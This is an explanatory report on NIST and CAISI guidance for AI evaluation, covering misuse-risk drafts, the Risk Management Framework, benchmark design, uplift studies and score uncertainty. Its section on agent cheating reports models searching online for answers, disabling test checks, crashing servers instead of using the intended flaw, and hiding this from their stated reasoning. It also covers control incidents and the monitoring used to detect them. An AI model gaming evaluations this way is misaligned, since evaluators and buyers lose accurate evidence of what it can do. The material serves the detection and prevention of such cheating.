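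Some commenters wanted more from the draft. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report incidents, advice on systems in which several agents interact, and tailored guidance for open and closed models. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute, supported the guidelines but thought them too vague about reproducibility, because AISI had asked for each evaluation to be described in enough detail to reproduce it without explaining which details were needed. Stanford HAI cited a transparency index showing that only three of 14 major developers were running evaluations of intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce.

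### What the second draft changed

AISI received comments from more than 70 experts and released a new version in January 2025. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the word "voluntary" now appears in the first sentence. The differences in what AISI recommended are more interesting:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat | Match safeguards to expected capabilities, considering the organization's risk tolerance |
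| Release | Modify, delay or cancel if the risk is too high | Modify or delay |
| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Choose for ability, with independence as one factor |
| Test conditions | Use a system "reasonably optimized" for the task | Maximize the model's performance on the task |

The first three changes give developers more freedom. The last adds work, because developers have to try different prompts, software tools and further training to find out what the model can do at its best. AISI also recommended testing throughout development and comparing the results with what happened after similar models came into use. It seems to be leaving more decisions to companies while expecting more of how they measure.

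The changes can also be traced to particular comments. Stanford HAI had suggested that AISI name the details needed to reproduce an evaluation, such as "data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters, evaluator models". The new draft lists the same five items in the same order. Stanford HAI had also wanted developers to release evaluation code where they could and to report publicly how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. The revised practice includes neither recommendation, though it still recommends measuring the overlap.

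Developers of open models got more of what they wanted. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists changes to support them, along with greater emphasis on marginal risk and new appendices on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. AISI also described the roles of eight other groups, including cloud providers, app stores and the public. The AI Alliance later said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, which is more concerned with safety, also praised the draft in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

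Marginal risk is a sensible measure because withholding a model achieves little if an attacker can already find the same help with a search engine. But AISI included existing models among the alternatives to compare against, so the baseline rises with every release, and the second draft doesn't resolve this. If ten successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by three percentage points over the previous one, every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the attacker's chances had risen by 30 points. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would avoid this problem.

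Five days after AISI released the second draft of AI 800-1, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the work. The comment period still ran until 15 March 2025, but the document has apparently stalled since then. Digital Policy Alert's timeline from December 2025 lists no later event, and NIST's list of the center's news shows no final version as of December 2026. The center has since written about benchmarks, statistics, monitoring and, most recently, uplift. These documents are mainly about measurement, and the center's guidance now largely omits the question of when a developer should hold a model back.

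### The Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework has lasted better, partly because Congress asked for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. It applies to AI of all kinds, and divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and how the organization will handle them.
- **Map:** work out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
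- **Measure:** test the system and track the risks found in mapping.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to treat first, and act on them.

Govern applies to all of an organization's work on AI risk, while NIST intends Map, Measure and Manage for particular systems and stages of their development. A bank that buys software to screen loan applications might map the risk that the software treats some groups unfairly, measure the error rates for each group, and then manage the problem by changing the software or sending doubtful cases to a person.

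Under Measure, organizations choose metrics for their most significant risks and record any risks that they can't or won't measure. They test under conditions similar to those of actual use, involve people who didn't build the system, and later check whether the measurements were useful. This is good advice, but it doesn't specify benchmarks or passing scores, so a company could follow it conscientiously and still rely on weak tests.

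NIST finished the Generative AI Profile, a companion document for generative AI, on 26 July 2024, the same day it released the first draft of AI 800-1 (Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources*, 2024). The Profile describes 12 risks, from confident false statements to help with weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. It is more skeptical about measurement than the framework. It warns that existing pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to real use, and advises against inferring general ability from narrow or anecdotal tests, including exams written for humans. For example, passing a bar exam does not show that a model can advise a client.

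On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comment. The diagram with the announcement shows the same four functions as version 1.0, including Measure. Until NIST finishes the new version, 1.0 remains the final text that a contract or law can cite.

### How voluntary text becomes hard to ignore

The federal government is a large customer and can use NIST's work when deciding what to buy. In March 2026 the center agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI. Their memorandum concerns USAi, which NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes as a secure platform and a "centralized procurement toolbox". Agencies can use USAi to try out chatbots, coding tools and software that summarizes documents.

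According to MeriTalk, the center's role includes choosing benchmarks, interpreting results and testing models hands-on. ExecutiveGov also lists guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterward. GSA wants the tests to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely, so the center will presumably face some pressure not to delay adoption.

The memorandum itself does not oblige AI companies to do anything. But if agencies choose between models partly on the center's tests, companies that want federal customers have a reason to do well on them. This could spread the center's methods further than a published guideline would, because companies can ignore a recommendation more easily than a question from a buyer.

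Contracts can make a NIST document binding. The Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. The legal force came from the contracts and from a law against making false claims to the government; NIST had no power to bring the case itself. A private hospital could similarly require an AI supplier to follow the Risk Management Framework, and sue if the supplier didn't.

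State legislatures have used NIST's texts in several ways. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, bans a few uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage self-harm. The law doesn't require anyone to use NIST's Generative AI Profile, but a company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of the profile or another recognized framework. Because the law refers to the latest version, NIST can change what counts as compliance with the profile without a vote by the Texas legislature.

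Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as originally enacted, required organizations that use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to have a reasonable risk management program, and it named NIST's framework as one of the standards for judging what is reasonable. The legislature then postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 amid arguments over its content, so the 2024 wording shows how a state can use a NIST document but may not reflect what companies there must do now. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards, but that requirement doesn't name a specific NIST document.

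SIIA had Colorado in mind when it warned, in its comments on AI 800-1, that regulators might require companies to comply with individual practices, even very difficult ones. A company that expects a recommendation to become law has good reason to push for weaker wording, even if it could accept the same recommendation as voluntary guidance. NIST may therefore find it harder to write demanding guidance as legislators borrow from it more often.

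NIST guidance can affect a negligence suit even if no law or contract mentions it. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and an expert witness may cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. The developer can cite the same guidance in its defense. Neither argument is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The court found the owners liable even though most tug operators didn't supply radios either. By the same reasoning, a judge could decide that a developer who followed common practice in AI testing wasn't careful enough.

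A company is free to ignore a NIST framework, but if it falsely advertises that it follows one, it may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against that deception.

### Taking the text abroad

A NIST guideline has no formal status in other countries. The United States usually seeks their agreement through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which develop AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42. A national member proposes a project, experts draft the text, and the members comment and vote, which commonly takes about three years. The United States takes part through the American National Standards Institute, a private organization, and NIST staff contribute as American experts.

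NIST's work on international standards can be worthwhile because World Trade Organization rules generally call for governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. Wording drafted at NIST could therefore end up in the law of a country where NIST has no direct influence.

NIST's "zero drafts" are meant to shorten the early stages. A committee that starts from a full text, which outsiders have already criticized, should reach a vote sooner than one that starts from a blank page. It may also keep much of NIST's structure, since people tend to edit what is in front of them, so the early choices matter. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts more than two million public models, told NIST that AI evaluation goes beyond TEVV, the subject of the planned standard, and includes exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. If the final standard treats these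 as outside proper testing, buyers may stop asking for them.

Lane quotes an earlier NIST plan that found relatively few measurement projects in SC 42, and none on measuring how deployed AI systems affect society.

The international network of AI institutes offers a quicker but less formal route. The Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were national governments and the European Union. NIST announced that the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published a list of key practices and open questions. Members can agree on such a list without a formal standards vote, and can include questions they can't yet answer. But buyers can't request certification against open questions, so the most settled practices will probably still have to go through a standards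 organization.

### Telling whether a standard works

All this effort assumes that standards do some good, which is hard to check. In her 2026 study for NIST, Lane finds no shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust. NIST's outside advisory committee had recommended in 2024 that the agency work on one. Lane proposes starting with a theory of change, an explicit account of how the work should lead to the result, with something to measure at each step.

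For a standard on reporting benchmark scores, the inputs would be staff time and money, the activities would be meetings and drafting, and the output would be the published standard. An outcome might be that more developers report how many attempts a model had at each problem, and the goal might be that buyers choose more suitable models. Counting published standards measures only the output. If few developers adopt the standard, Lane suggests at least two possible reasons with different remedies. They may not have heard of it, in which case NIST should publicize it, or it may not suit their needs, in which case the drafters set the wrong goals.

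Even wide adoption wouldn't prove that the standard worked. If companies that adopt it have half as many failures as those that don't, the adopters may simply have been more careful to begin with. Evaluators need a comparison group and measurements from before the standard existed, so they have to plan the study early. Measuring the standard's effect is especially difficult in AI, where new models could change the failure rate for everyone during the study.

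Lane notes that randomized trials can be extremely expensive, though studies that use existing data may be cheap. She cites a federal task force that proposed spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation of a national AI research program, a little over 1 percent of the program's budget, which would have been $2.6 billion over six years.

Her approach is still a sketch, as she says, and it covers only documents from standards organizations, which excludes NIST's own guidelines. It would be fairly easy to extend. Researchers could start with the two drafts of AI 800-1 and look at which of the listed details developers reported before and after January 2025, and whether outsiders became better at reproducing their results.

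## How do the guidelines say an evaluation should be designed and run?

NIST's advice on testing a model is spread across several documents, none of which covers the whole process. The TEVV-Athlon framework is for planning an assessment, and AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, one common kind of test. Other documents cover cheating by agents, uplift studies, and monitoring after release.

An example shows how they fit together. Suppose a state benefits agency has 300 caseworkers who decide appeals. Each appeal has a file of about 80 pages, including letters, medical reports and earlier decisions. The agency wants a language model to summarize each file on one page. Three vendors offer models and advertise excellent benchmark scores.

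### Planning the assessment

The agency could start with the TEVV-Athlon framework (NIST AI 200-2), on which NIST took comments until 6 October 2026. NIST intends it for many kinds of AI, from simple statistical models to agents. An organization puts a system through Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. For the agency, one Block might be whether summaries include every legal deadline. An Event might be a session in which caseworkers try out the summaries, and a Tool might be a program that compares the dates in a summary with those in the file.

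*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". In the first, the agency would write down its objective, perhaps that caseworkers should decide appeals faster without overlooking facts that help the claimant. It would then choose what to measure and build the tests, run them on the three models, and work out what the results mean for its decision. At the last stage, it might conclude that one model handles typed files well but that nobody has tested it on handwritten letters.

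This order is helpful because an agency that starts from its own objective would soon notice that none of the vendors' advertised scores concerned 80-page case files. If it started from those scores, as buyers are easily tempted to do, it would probably ask which model had the highest one.

Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, reports that NIST also warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. NIST therefore recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions. Marks expects organizations to turn the framework into a checklist anyway, because auditors want evidence and executives want simple results. He would ask what the evaluators were trying to find out, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions affected the results, and what they didn't test. These are good questions for a vendor too, because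 many buyers will receive a vendor's report instead of running every test themselves.

Marks considers the framework's flexibility part of its value, and he is probably right for a single organization, but it makes results harder to compare. If a neighboring state's agency builds its own assessment with different Events, neither agency can easily use the other's findings, and vendors have to go through both assessments. The framework is a sensible planning aid, but it does little to address the shortage of shared tests.

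### Setting the objective

AI 800-2 could guide one part of the agency's plan. NIST released the draft in January 2026, mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI. It says automated benchmarks are particularly useful for organizations with little time, expertise or money, and the agency is probably one of them.

AI 800-2 does not seem to have a final version yet. NIST's news list for the center shows none as of December 2026. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the January draft. The guide builds on AI 800-2 and is written for outside evaluators. It is a useful companion because it gives more specific advice on getting the best performance out of a model during a test.

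The center wants evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). The International Network advises them to define the ability being tested precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the ability's components separately. For example, "good at summarizing" is too vague. The agency might instead ask whether a summary includes the facts that decide the case, adds anything false, or reveals private information about other people. A model that omits medical reports and one that invents them could get the same overall score, but the agency would need to handle the two models very differently.

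The objective also determines whether to measure average performance or the extremes. Researchers at Princeton University, who commented on the draft, note that the center already lists measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice. Worst cases matter a lot for appeals, because even when average performance is high, a claimant can lose if the summary leaves out the one letter that would have won the case.

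Civil rights groups thought the center had neglected another objective, detecting discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organizations made this case in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether several models steered homebuyers by race when recommending houses. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure, and that a well-run evaluation can still miss discrimination if nobody has made detecting it an objective.

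The groups want evaluators to look for disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means a model gives different answers to identical requests from people in different protected groups. The agency could test for this by changing only the claimant's name in a file and comparing the summaries. Disparate impact means the results are worse for one group even if the model treats every file alike. For example, a model might make more mistakes with letters in translated or broken English, which would hurt immigrants most.

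NFHA is right that average accuracy could hide both problems. A voluntary document can't deliver some of its proposals, which ask NIST to "require" certain tests and monitoring. But NIST could easily recommend these checks for uses such as housing, lending and public benefits, and doing so would fit the draft's emphasis on stating the purpose first.

### Choosing a benchmark

Smith reports that the center considers benchmarks most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well when judgments are subjective, conditions change, or people take part in the task. Summaries are therefore hard to benchmark fully. A program can easily check whether a deadline is correct, but two good summaries may share few sentences, and it is hard to check automatically whether either is fair to the claimant.

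The International Network suggests first surveying the public benchmarks and reading some of their questions. Evaluators should then write down whether each benchmark directly measures the ability they want to evaluate, measures something related, or predicts a later outcome. A test on summarizing news articles would only measure something related to the agency's task, because journalists usually put the main point at the top, while the decisive fact in a case file might be on page 63.

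The questions also have to be of the right difficulty. If the three models score 96, 97 and 97 percent on a benchmark, it is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. A human baseline helps the agency interpret a score. If its caseworkers find 98 percent of the deadlines, a model that finds 90 percent does worse than they do. More questions make a result more precise, and varied questions support broader conclusions, so 200 varied files would be better than 200 similar ones.

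The other main concern is contamination, the leak of test questions into training data. The agency has an advantage here because its closed cases are confidential and very unlikely to be in any training data. It could remove the personal details from 200 of them and use them as a private test. However, the network's guide covers only existing benchmarks, not how to build new ones.

The network also warns that automation can distort the choice of what to measure, because evaluators may favor whatever a machine can score. The agency could test dates and benefit amounts well but never test whether a summary represents the claimant's argument fairly.

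NFHA found the same gap in housing, where existing benchmarks weren't designed to detect discriminatory steering. It asked NIST and the center to put resources into public benchmarks for housing, lending, employment and other sensitive areas. This may be its most useful proposal, because fifty state agencies could share a good benchmark on benefits files.

### Settings and tools

The evaluation protocol is the full set of procedures for choosing a test's questions, wording the prompts, running the model and scoring its output. Princeton University's comment lists the center's four design principles for a protocol as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization, which often conflict with one another.

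Giving all three models the same prompt can make the comparison unfair, because models respond differently to the same wording and a prompt that suits one may make another look worse than it is. The International Network therefore separates producing the answers from judging them. Evaluators should always judge every model's output by the same criteria, but whether they should also use identical prompts depends on what they want to know. If the agency plans to write one prompt and not adjust it, it should test all three models with that prompt. If it plans to tune the prompt to whichever model it buys, it should tune one for each model and spend equal effort on all three.

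This tuning is part of performance optimization, which the network calls capability elicitation. Evaluators may underestimate a model if they skip it, but if they tune too much they may overfit, which means adapting the setup so closely to the test questions that the score won't hold up on new ones. To avoid this, the agency could tune its prompts on 50 files and score the models on 200 others. The network also wants evaluators to record each change, the reason for it, and its effect.

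External validity means that the test resembles real use. The agency's test files should be as long and untidy as the real ones, with crooked scans and duplicate letters. Cleaning them up would make scoring easier, but the results would be less informative.

The time needed to check summaries grows quickly with the size of the test. Running three models on 200 files, with five attempts per file, produces 3,000 summaries. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to check one, checking them all would take 500 hours. The agency might therefore let a program check the dates in every summary and have people read 300 of them, which would take 50 hours.

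Some settings affect the score directly. Smith mentions reasoning effort (how much work a model does before it answers) and internet access. The center treats the decision to allow internet access as especially important because a model may find the answers online.

The Princeton researchers objected most to how the draft handles repeated attempts. The center treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers consider repetition essential because it is the only way to tell whether a model behaves consistently. Suppose two models each summarize 70 percent of the files correctly. Model A always fails on the same 30 files out of 100, perhaps the handwritten ones, while Model B has a 30 percent chance of failing on any file each time. A single run would give both models about the same score. Over five attempts, however, Model A would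 get 70 files right every time, and Model B would be expected to get only about 17 right every time (0.7⁵ is about 17 percent). The agency could keep handwritten files away from Model A, but it would have no such remedy for Model B, which could fail on any file.

The researchers tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They measured reliability by combining consistency between attempts, robustness to changes such as a reworded request, and a model's ability to predict its own failures. They call the findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks. Still, the effect of rewording seems well worth testing for an agency whose 300 caseworkers will all phrase their requests differently.

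### Scoring

Automated scoring often uses a second language model, called a judge, to grade the answers against a written rubric. The International Network advises evaluators to compare the judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample and to check the judge for bias. For instance, if the agency used one vendor's model as the judge, it should check whether the judge favors that vendor's summaries.

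NFHA's housing test shows why human review matters. Its staff used automated scoring but also audited the raw data by hand, and they found false statements by the models and faults in the prompt templates, both of which the automated scoring had missed. Template faults are particularly dangerous when comparing models. For example, if a template leaves half of each file out of the prompt, every model will look bad for a reason unrelated to its ability.

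The answer key may also be wrong. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. An agent that solved a task and was confident of its answer could be marked wrong and therefore look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks whose answers they had verified, nearly all the agents appeared better at predicting their own success.

These problems suggest that the agency should read a few dozen complete outputs before relying on any average. Reading them is tedious, but it would catch many of the mistakes that make an evaluation worthless.

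### Reporting, and what a score says about real use

The center advises evaluators to report the uncertainty of a score, for example with a confidence interval, and to avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. For instance, the agency could report that Model B included every legal deadline in 94 percent of its summaries of 200 typed English files, with five attempts per file. This is better than claiming that "Model B is 94 percent accurate" because readers can see that the result doesn't cover handwritten letters or invented facts.

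According to the Princeton comment, the center also suggests considering results for individual questions alongside the averages. The center lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers go further and consider transcripts necessary for judging safety. When they examined transcripts from τ-bench, they found that the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds, which the final accuracy scores wouldn't have shown.

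Some readers of these reports won't be engineers. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks the center to take such readers into account. An insurer may see only the headline figure, so important qualifications have to appear next to it.

Several commenters doubt that benchmarks show much about real use. The Princeton researchers cite a growing number of field reports in which agents did worse in practice than on benchmarks. They add that 90 percent accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but not for one that works alone. NFHA wants evaluators in high-stakes areas to add human review, red-teaming and field tests. NIST's own ARIA pilot gives some support to these doubts, since one meal-planning application received very different risk scores when tested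 with fixed prompts and with ordinary users.

The center has partly conceded the point by acknowledging that benchmarks can't meet every objective. They are still useful, though more for eliminating bad models than for approving good ones. If a model misses the deadline in a fifth of the agency's test files, it will probably miss many deadlines in real files too, and the agency can reject it without a field test. A good score is weaker evidence, because real files may differ from the test files and caseworkers may use the summaries in unexpected ways.

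### When agents cheat

So far, the agency's model has only read a file and written a summary. An agent could also use tools to search the case system, open the documents it needs and save the result, which would give it new ways to cheat on the evaluation.

In the center's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (late 2025), Hamin and Edelman count a model as cheating whenever it exploits a gap between a task's purpose and its design, even if it breaks no stated rule.

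In what the guidelines call solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer. The agency's agent might find a caseworker's old summary in the same folder and copy it. It would score well on closed cases but would have no summary to copy for a new appeal. In grader gaming, the model exploits a weakness in the scoring. If a program checks only whether the summary contains every deadline, the agent could pass by listing every date in the file.

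The center searched the logs of its past evaluations and found both kinds. Hamin and Edelman give these rates as lower bounds:

| Benchmark | Intended task | How models cheated | Share of logs with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text | Searched the internet for the text or a walkthrough | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a bug in real software | Looked up or installed a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
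| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a bug in real software | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Attack a server through a specified security flaw | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are low, but even a few cheats can change a ranking. Suppose one model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, while another solves 47 without cheating and passes five more by cheating. The second model scores 52 to the first model's 50, although it is worse at the skill being tested. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* adds that such comparisons in effect penalize models that keep closer to the intent of their instructions.

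Other testers have found larger effects. Scale AI, an evaluation company cited by NIST, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When the company blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated on most of them. More capable models generally cheated more often. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that every model the UK's AI Security Institute had tested for cheating had attempted it. The center's rates from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to newer models.

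A transcript is better evidence of cheating than the model's own account because it includes the agent's actions. The UK institute found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. In the agency's test, the transcript would show the agent opening the old summary shortly before writing its own.

People can't read thousands of long transcripts, and spot checks easily miss rare behavior. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore recommends using language models as reviewers. The center's staff began with reviewers designed to flag too much, perhaps every internet search, then examined the flagged cases themselves and refined the rules. They had several models review the same transcript and treated disagreements as a sign that a rule was unclear. The reviewers were more reliable when given the intended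 solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating.

The center also changed its tests. It now runs coding evaluations offline, and in cybersecurity evaluations it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites. Other remedies include deleting files that contain the answer and adding checks that the agent can't see. The center also relaxed one rule. It used to tell agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any additional details about the flaw, but decided that this was too broad because a human security researcher would often download the program's source code and inspect it. Agents may now do that, but they may not look up published analyses or attack code. The center now also tells them that crashing the server in some other way counts as a failure.

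The center had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this only by reading the transcripts that the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a setting. The center wants benchmark developers to publish such specifications. A standards body should be good at solving this kind of problem, since the main difficulty is getting everyone to agree.

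An agent under test may also do something worse than cheat. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for handling control incidents. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and thereby compromises the operator's rules or security measures. The benefits agency's agent would probably cause one if it gave itself access to sealed files. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For example, evaluators should preserve evidence, shut down the activity, and verify the containment before they restart the agent. The advice is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so evaluators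 of a summarizing tool would rarely need all of it.

### Measuring uplift

A benchmark can show that a model writes accurate summaries, but not whether the agency's caseworkers decide appeals better with them. An uplift study could show that. The International Network's guide leaves such studies out and refers readers to the research organization RAND. The center's draft on the subject, SP 2400-801, helps fill that gap, but NIST is still taking comments on it, so its recommendations may change. Either way, anyone who runs an uplift study has to make a few basic choices.

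One design choice is the comparison group. The agency could randomly assign half of a group of caseworkers to use the summaries. If it let them volunteer, the enthusiasts might all end up using the summaries, and they may be faster workers anyway. The other half should have everything they normally use, including the existing search software. Giving them only paper files would make the model look more helpful than it is.

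The participants should resemble the people whose performance matters. This is easy for the agency, which can use its own staff, but much harder in a study of biological weapons, because the researchers have to decide whether they are worried about novices or people with some laboratory training. A model may help novices a great deal but barely help people with training. Participants who have never used a chatbot may also get less out of the model than practiced users.

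The researchers also have to choose an outcome measure, preferably before they see any results. If caseworkers with summaries took 40 minutes per appeal instead of 60, but made the wrong decision in 9 percent of cases instead of 6 percent, the agency might be tempted to report only the time saved. Errors could increase even with a very good model if caseworkers trusted the summaries and stopped reading the files. To make the comparison fair, a senior reviewer should judge the decisions without knowing who had used the model.

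Uplift studies are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. If ten of 20 people succeed with a model and six of 20 succeed without it, the difference could well be due to chance. Participants know whether they have the model, which may affect how hard they try, and someone in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot. By the time the results are ready, the developer may have released a better model. Uplift studies still provide the most direct evidence on whether a model changes what people can do, but few organizations could afford one for every new version. The agency might reasonably run one study before it buys a model and use its cheaper benchmark for later updates.

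### After release

The remaining document, AI 800-4, covers monitoring after deployment. It identifies current practices and challenges, which NIST drew from workshops with practitioners and a systematic literature review. The center found that monitoring methods are still at an early stage, so NIST couldn't expect a ready-made procedure.

The agency could start by having a senior caseworker compare 50 summaries with the full files each week. It could record which parts of the summaries caseworkers correct most often, and rerun its private benchmark whenever the vendor updates the model. These checks would also help it find out whether its original tests had predicted real performance.

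NFHA wants monitoring to be a standard part of evaluation in high-stakes areas, and points out that automated scoring stops working if the company behind the judge model withdraws it. A replacement judge may be stricter, which would make the summaries seem worse even though they had not changed. The agency could reduce this risk by having both judges grade the same summaries before it switches.

NIST also presents a mathematical proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof, announced in June 2026, extends to AI the logic Kurt Gödel used to show that formal systems of mathematics have unavoidable limits (NIST, 2026). A benefits office also has practical reasons for continuous monitoring. If the state introduces a new appeal form in March, the tests from January won't show whether the model can read it.

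## How certain is a benchmark score?

AI 800-2 advises evaluators to report how uncertain a score is, but the size of that uncertainty depends on what they want to measure. An evaluator can know a model's score on one set of questions quite precisely and still be unsure how it would do on other questions of the same kind. NIST AI 800-3, which the center and the Information Technology Laboratory published in February 2026, separates these two kinds of uncertainty and explains how to calculate each.

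### Two meanings of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

For example, a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can spell 20 particular words only has to allow for the pupil having a good or bad day on the spelling test. If she wants to know whether the pupil can spell words at that grade level, she also has to allow for luck in which 20 words she picked.

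Most people who read a benchmark score want generalized accuracy, even if they don't realize it. A hospital, for example, needs to know how well a model will answer its patients' questions, which won't be the ones in a medical benchmark. Benchmark accuracy is more useful when the specific questions matter, such as when a developer checks whether an update has worsened a model's answers to a fixed list of requests. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, says evaluators may choose either measure but should state which one they chose.

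### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and an evaluator asks a model each question 10 times. The model has a 0.9 chance of success on each try at the 60 easier questions and a 0.4 chance on each try at the other 40. Its mean accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

The standard error is roughly how far a measured score tends to fall from the true value by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance behind it into two parts:

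- **Within questions (W).** The model may get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. If its chance of success is p, the variance of one try is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the easier questions and 0.24 for the harder ones. The average over all 100 questions is 0.15.
- **Between questions (B).** Another set of 100 questions might contain more easy ones or fewer. The chances of success vary around their mean of 0.70 with a variance of 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06.

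With n questions and K tries at each, the standard errors are:

Benchmark accuracy: √(W / nK)

Generalized accuracy: √(B / n + W / nK)

The first formula has no B because the questions are fixed. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

| | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.15/1,000 = 0.00015 | 0.06/100 + 0.15/1,000 = 0.00075 |
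| Standard error | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 95% interval | 70 ± 2.4 points | 70 ± 5.4 points |

Both columns have the same score and the same 1,000 answers, but the second interval is more than twice as wide. This could change a decision. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 75 percent, the first interval would put this model safely below the threshold and the second would not. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a score alone gives no guidance in such cases. If the danger threshold were 25 percent, few people would consider a model that scored 24.9 percent harmless and one that scored 25.1 percent risky.

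Asking each question 100 times instead of 10 would reduce the standard error for benchmark accuracy from 1.2 points to 0.4, but the one for generalized accuracy only from 2.7 to 2.5. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would reduce the error for generalized accuracy to 1.4, with the same number of tries as the original test. Good questions are expensive to write, though, so repetition may be all an evaluator can afford. Benchmark accuracy also requires some repetition, because an evaluator can't estimate W from a single try per question.

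Miller warns against treating the 1,000 answers as if they came from 1,000 separate questions, because answers to the same question aren't independent. In this example, that mistake gives a standard error of 1.4 points, about half the correct figure for generalized accuracy.

Another shortcut, lowering the model's temperature, changes what the evaluator is measuring. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers. At a temperature of zero, the model gives essentially the same answer every time, so W disappears. But if the 100 questions were all yes-or-no questions, the model would always choose its likelier answer, get the 60 easier ones right and the 40 harder ones wrong, and score 60 percent instead of 70. Miller advises changing the temperature only to study the model at that temperature.

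### Two models three points apart

Suppose a second model scores 73 percent on the same test, with about the same variances. To compare the two models, the evaluator needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. Many readers would instead check whether the two confidence intervals overlap, but the intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

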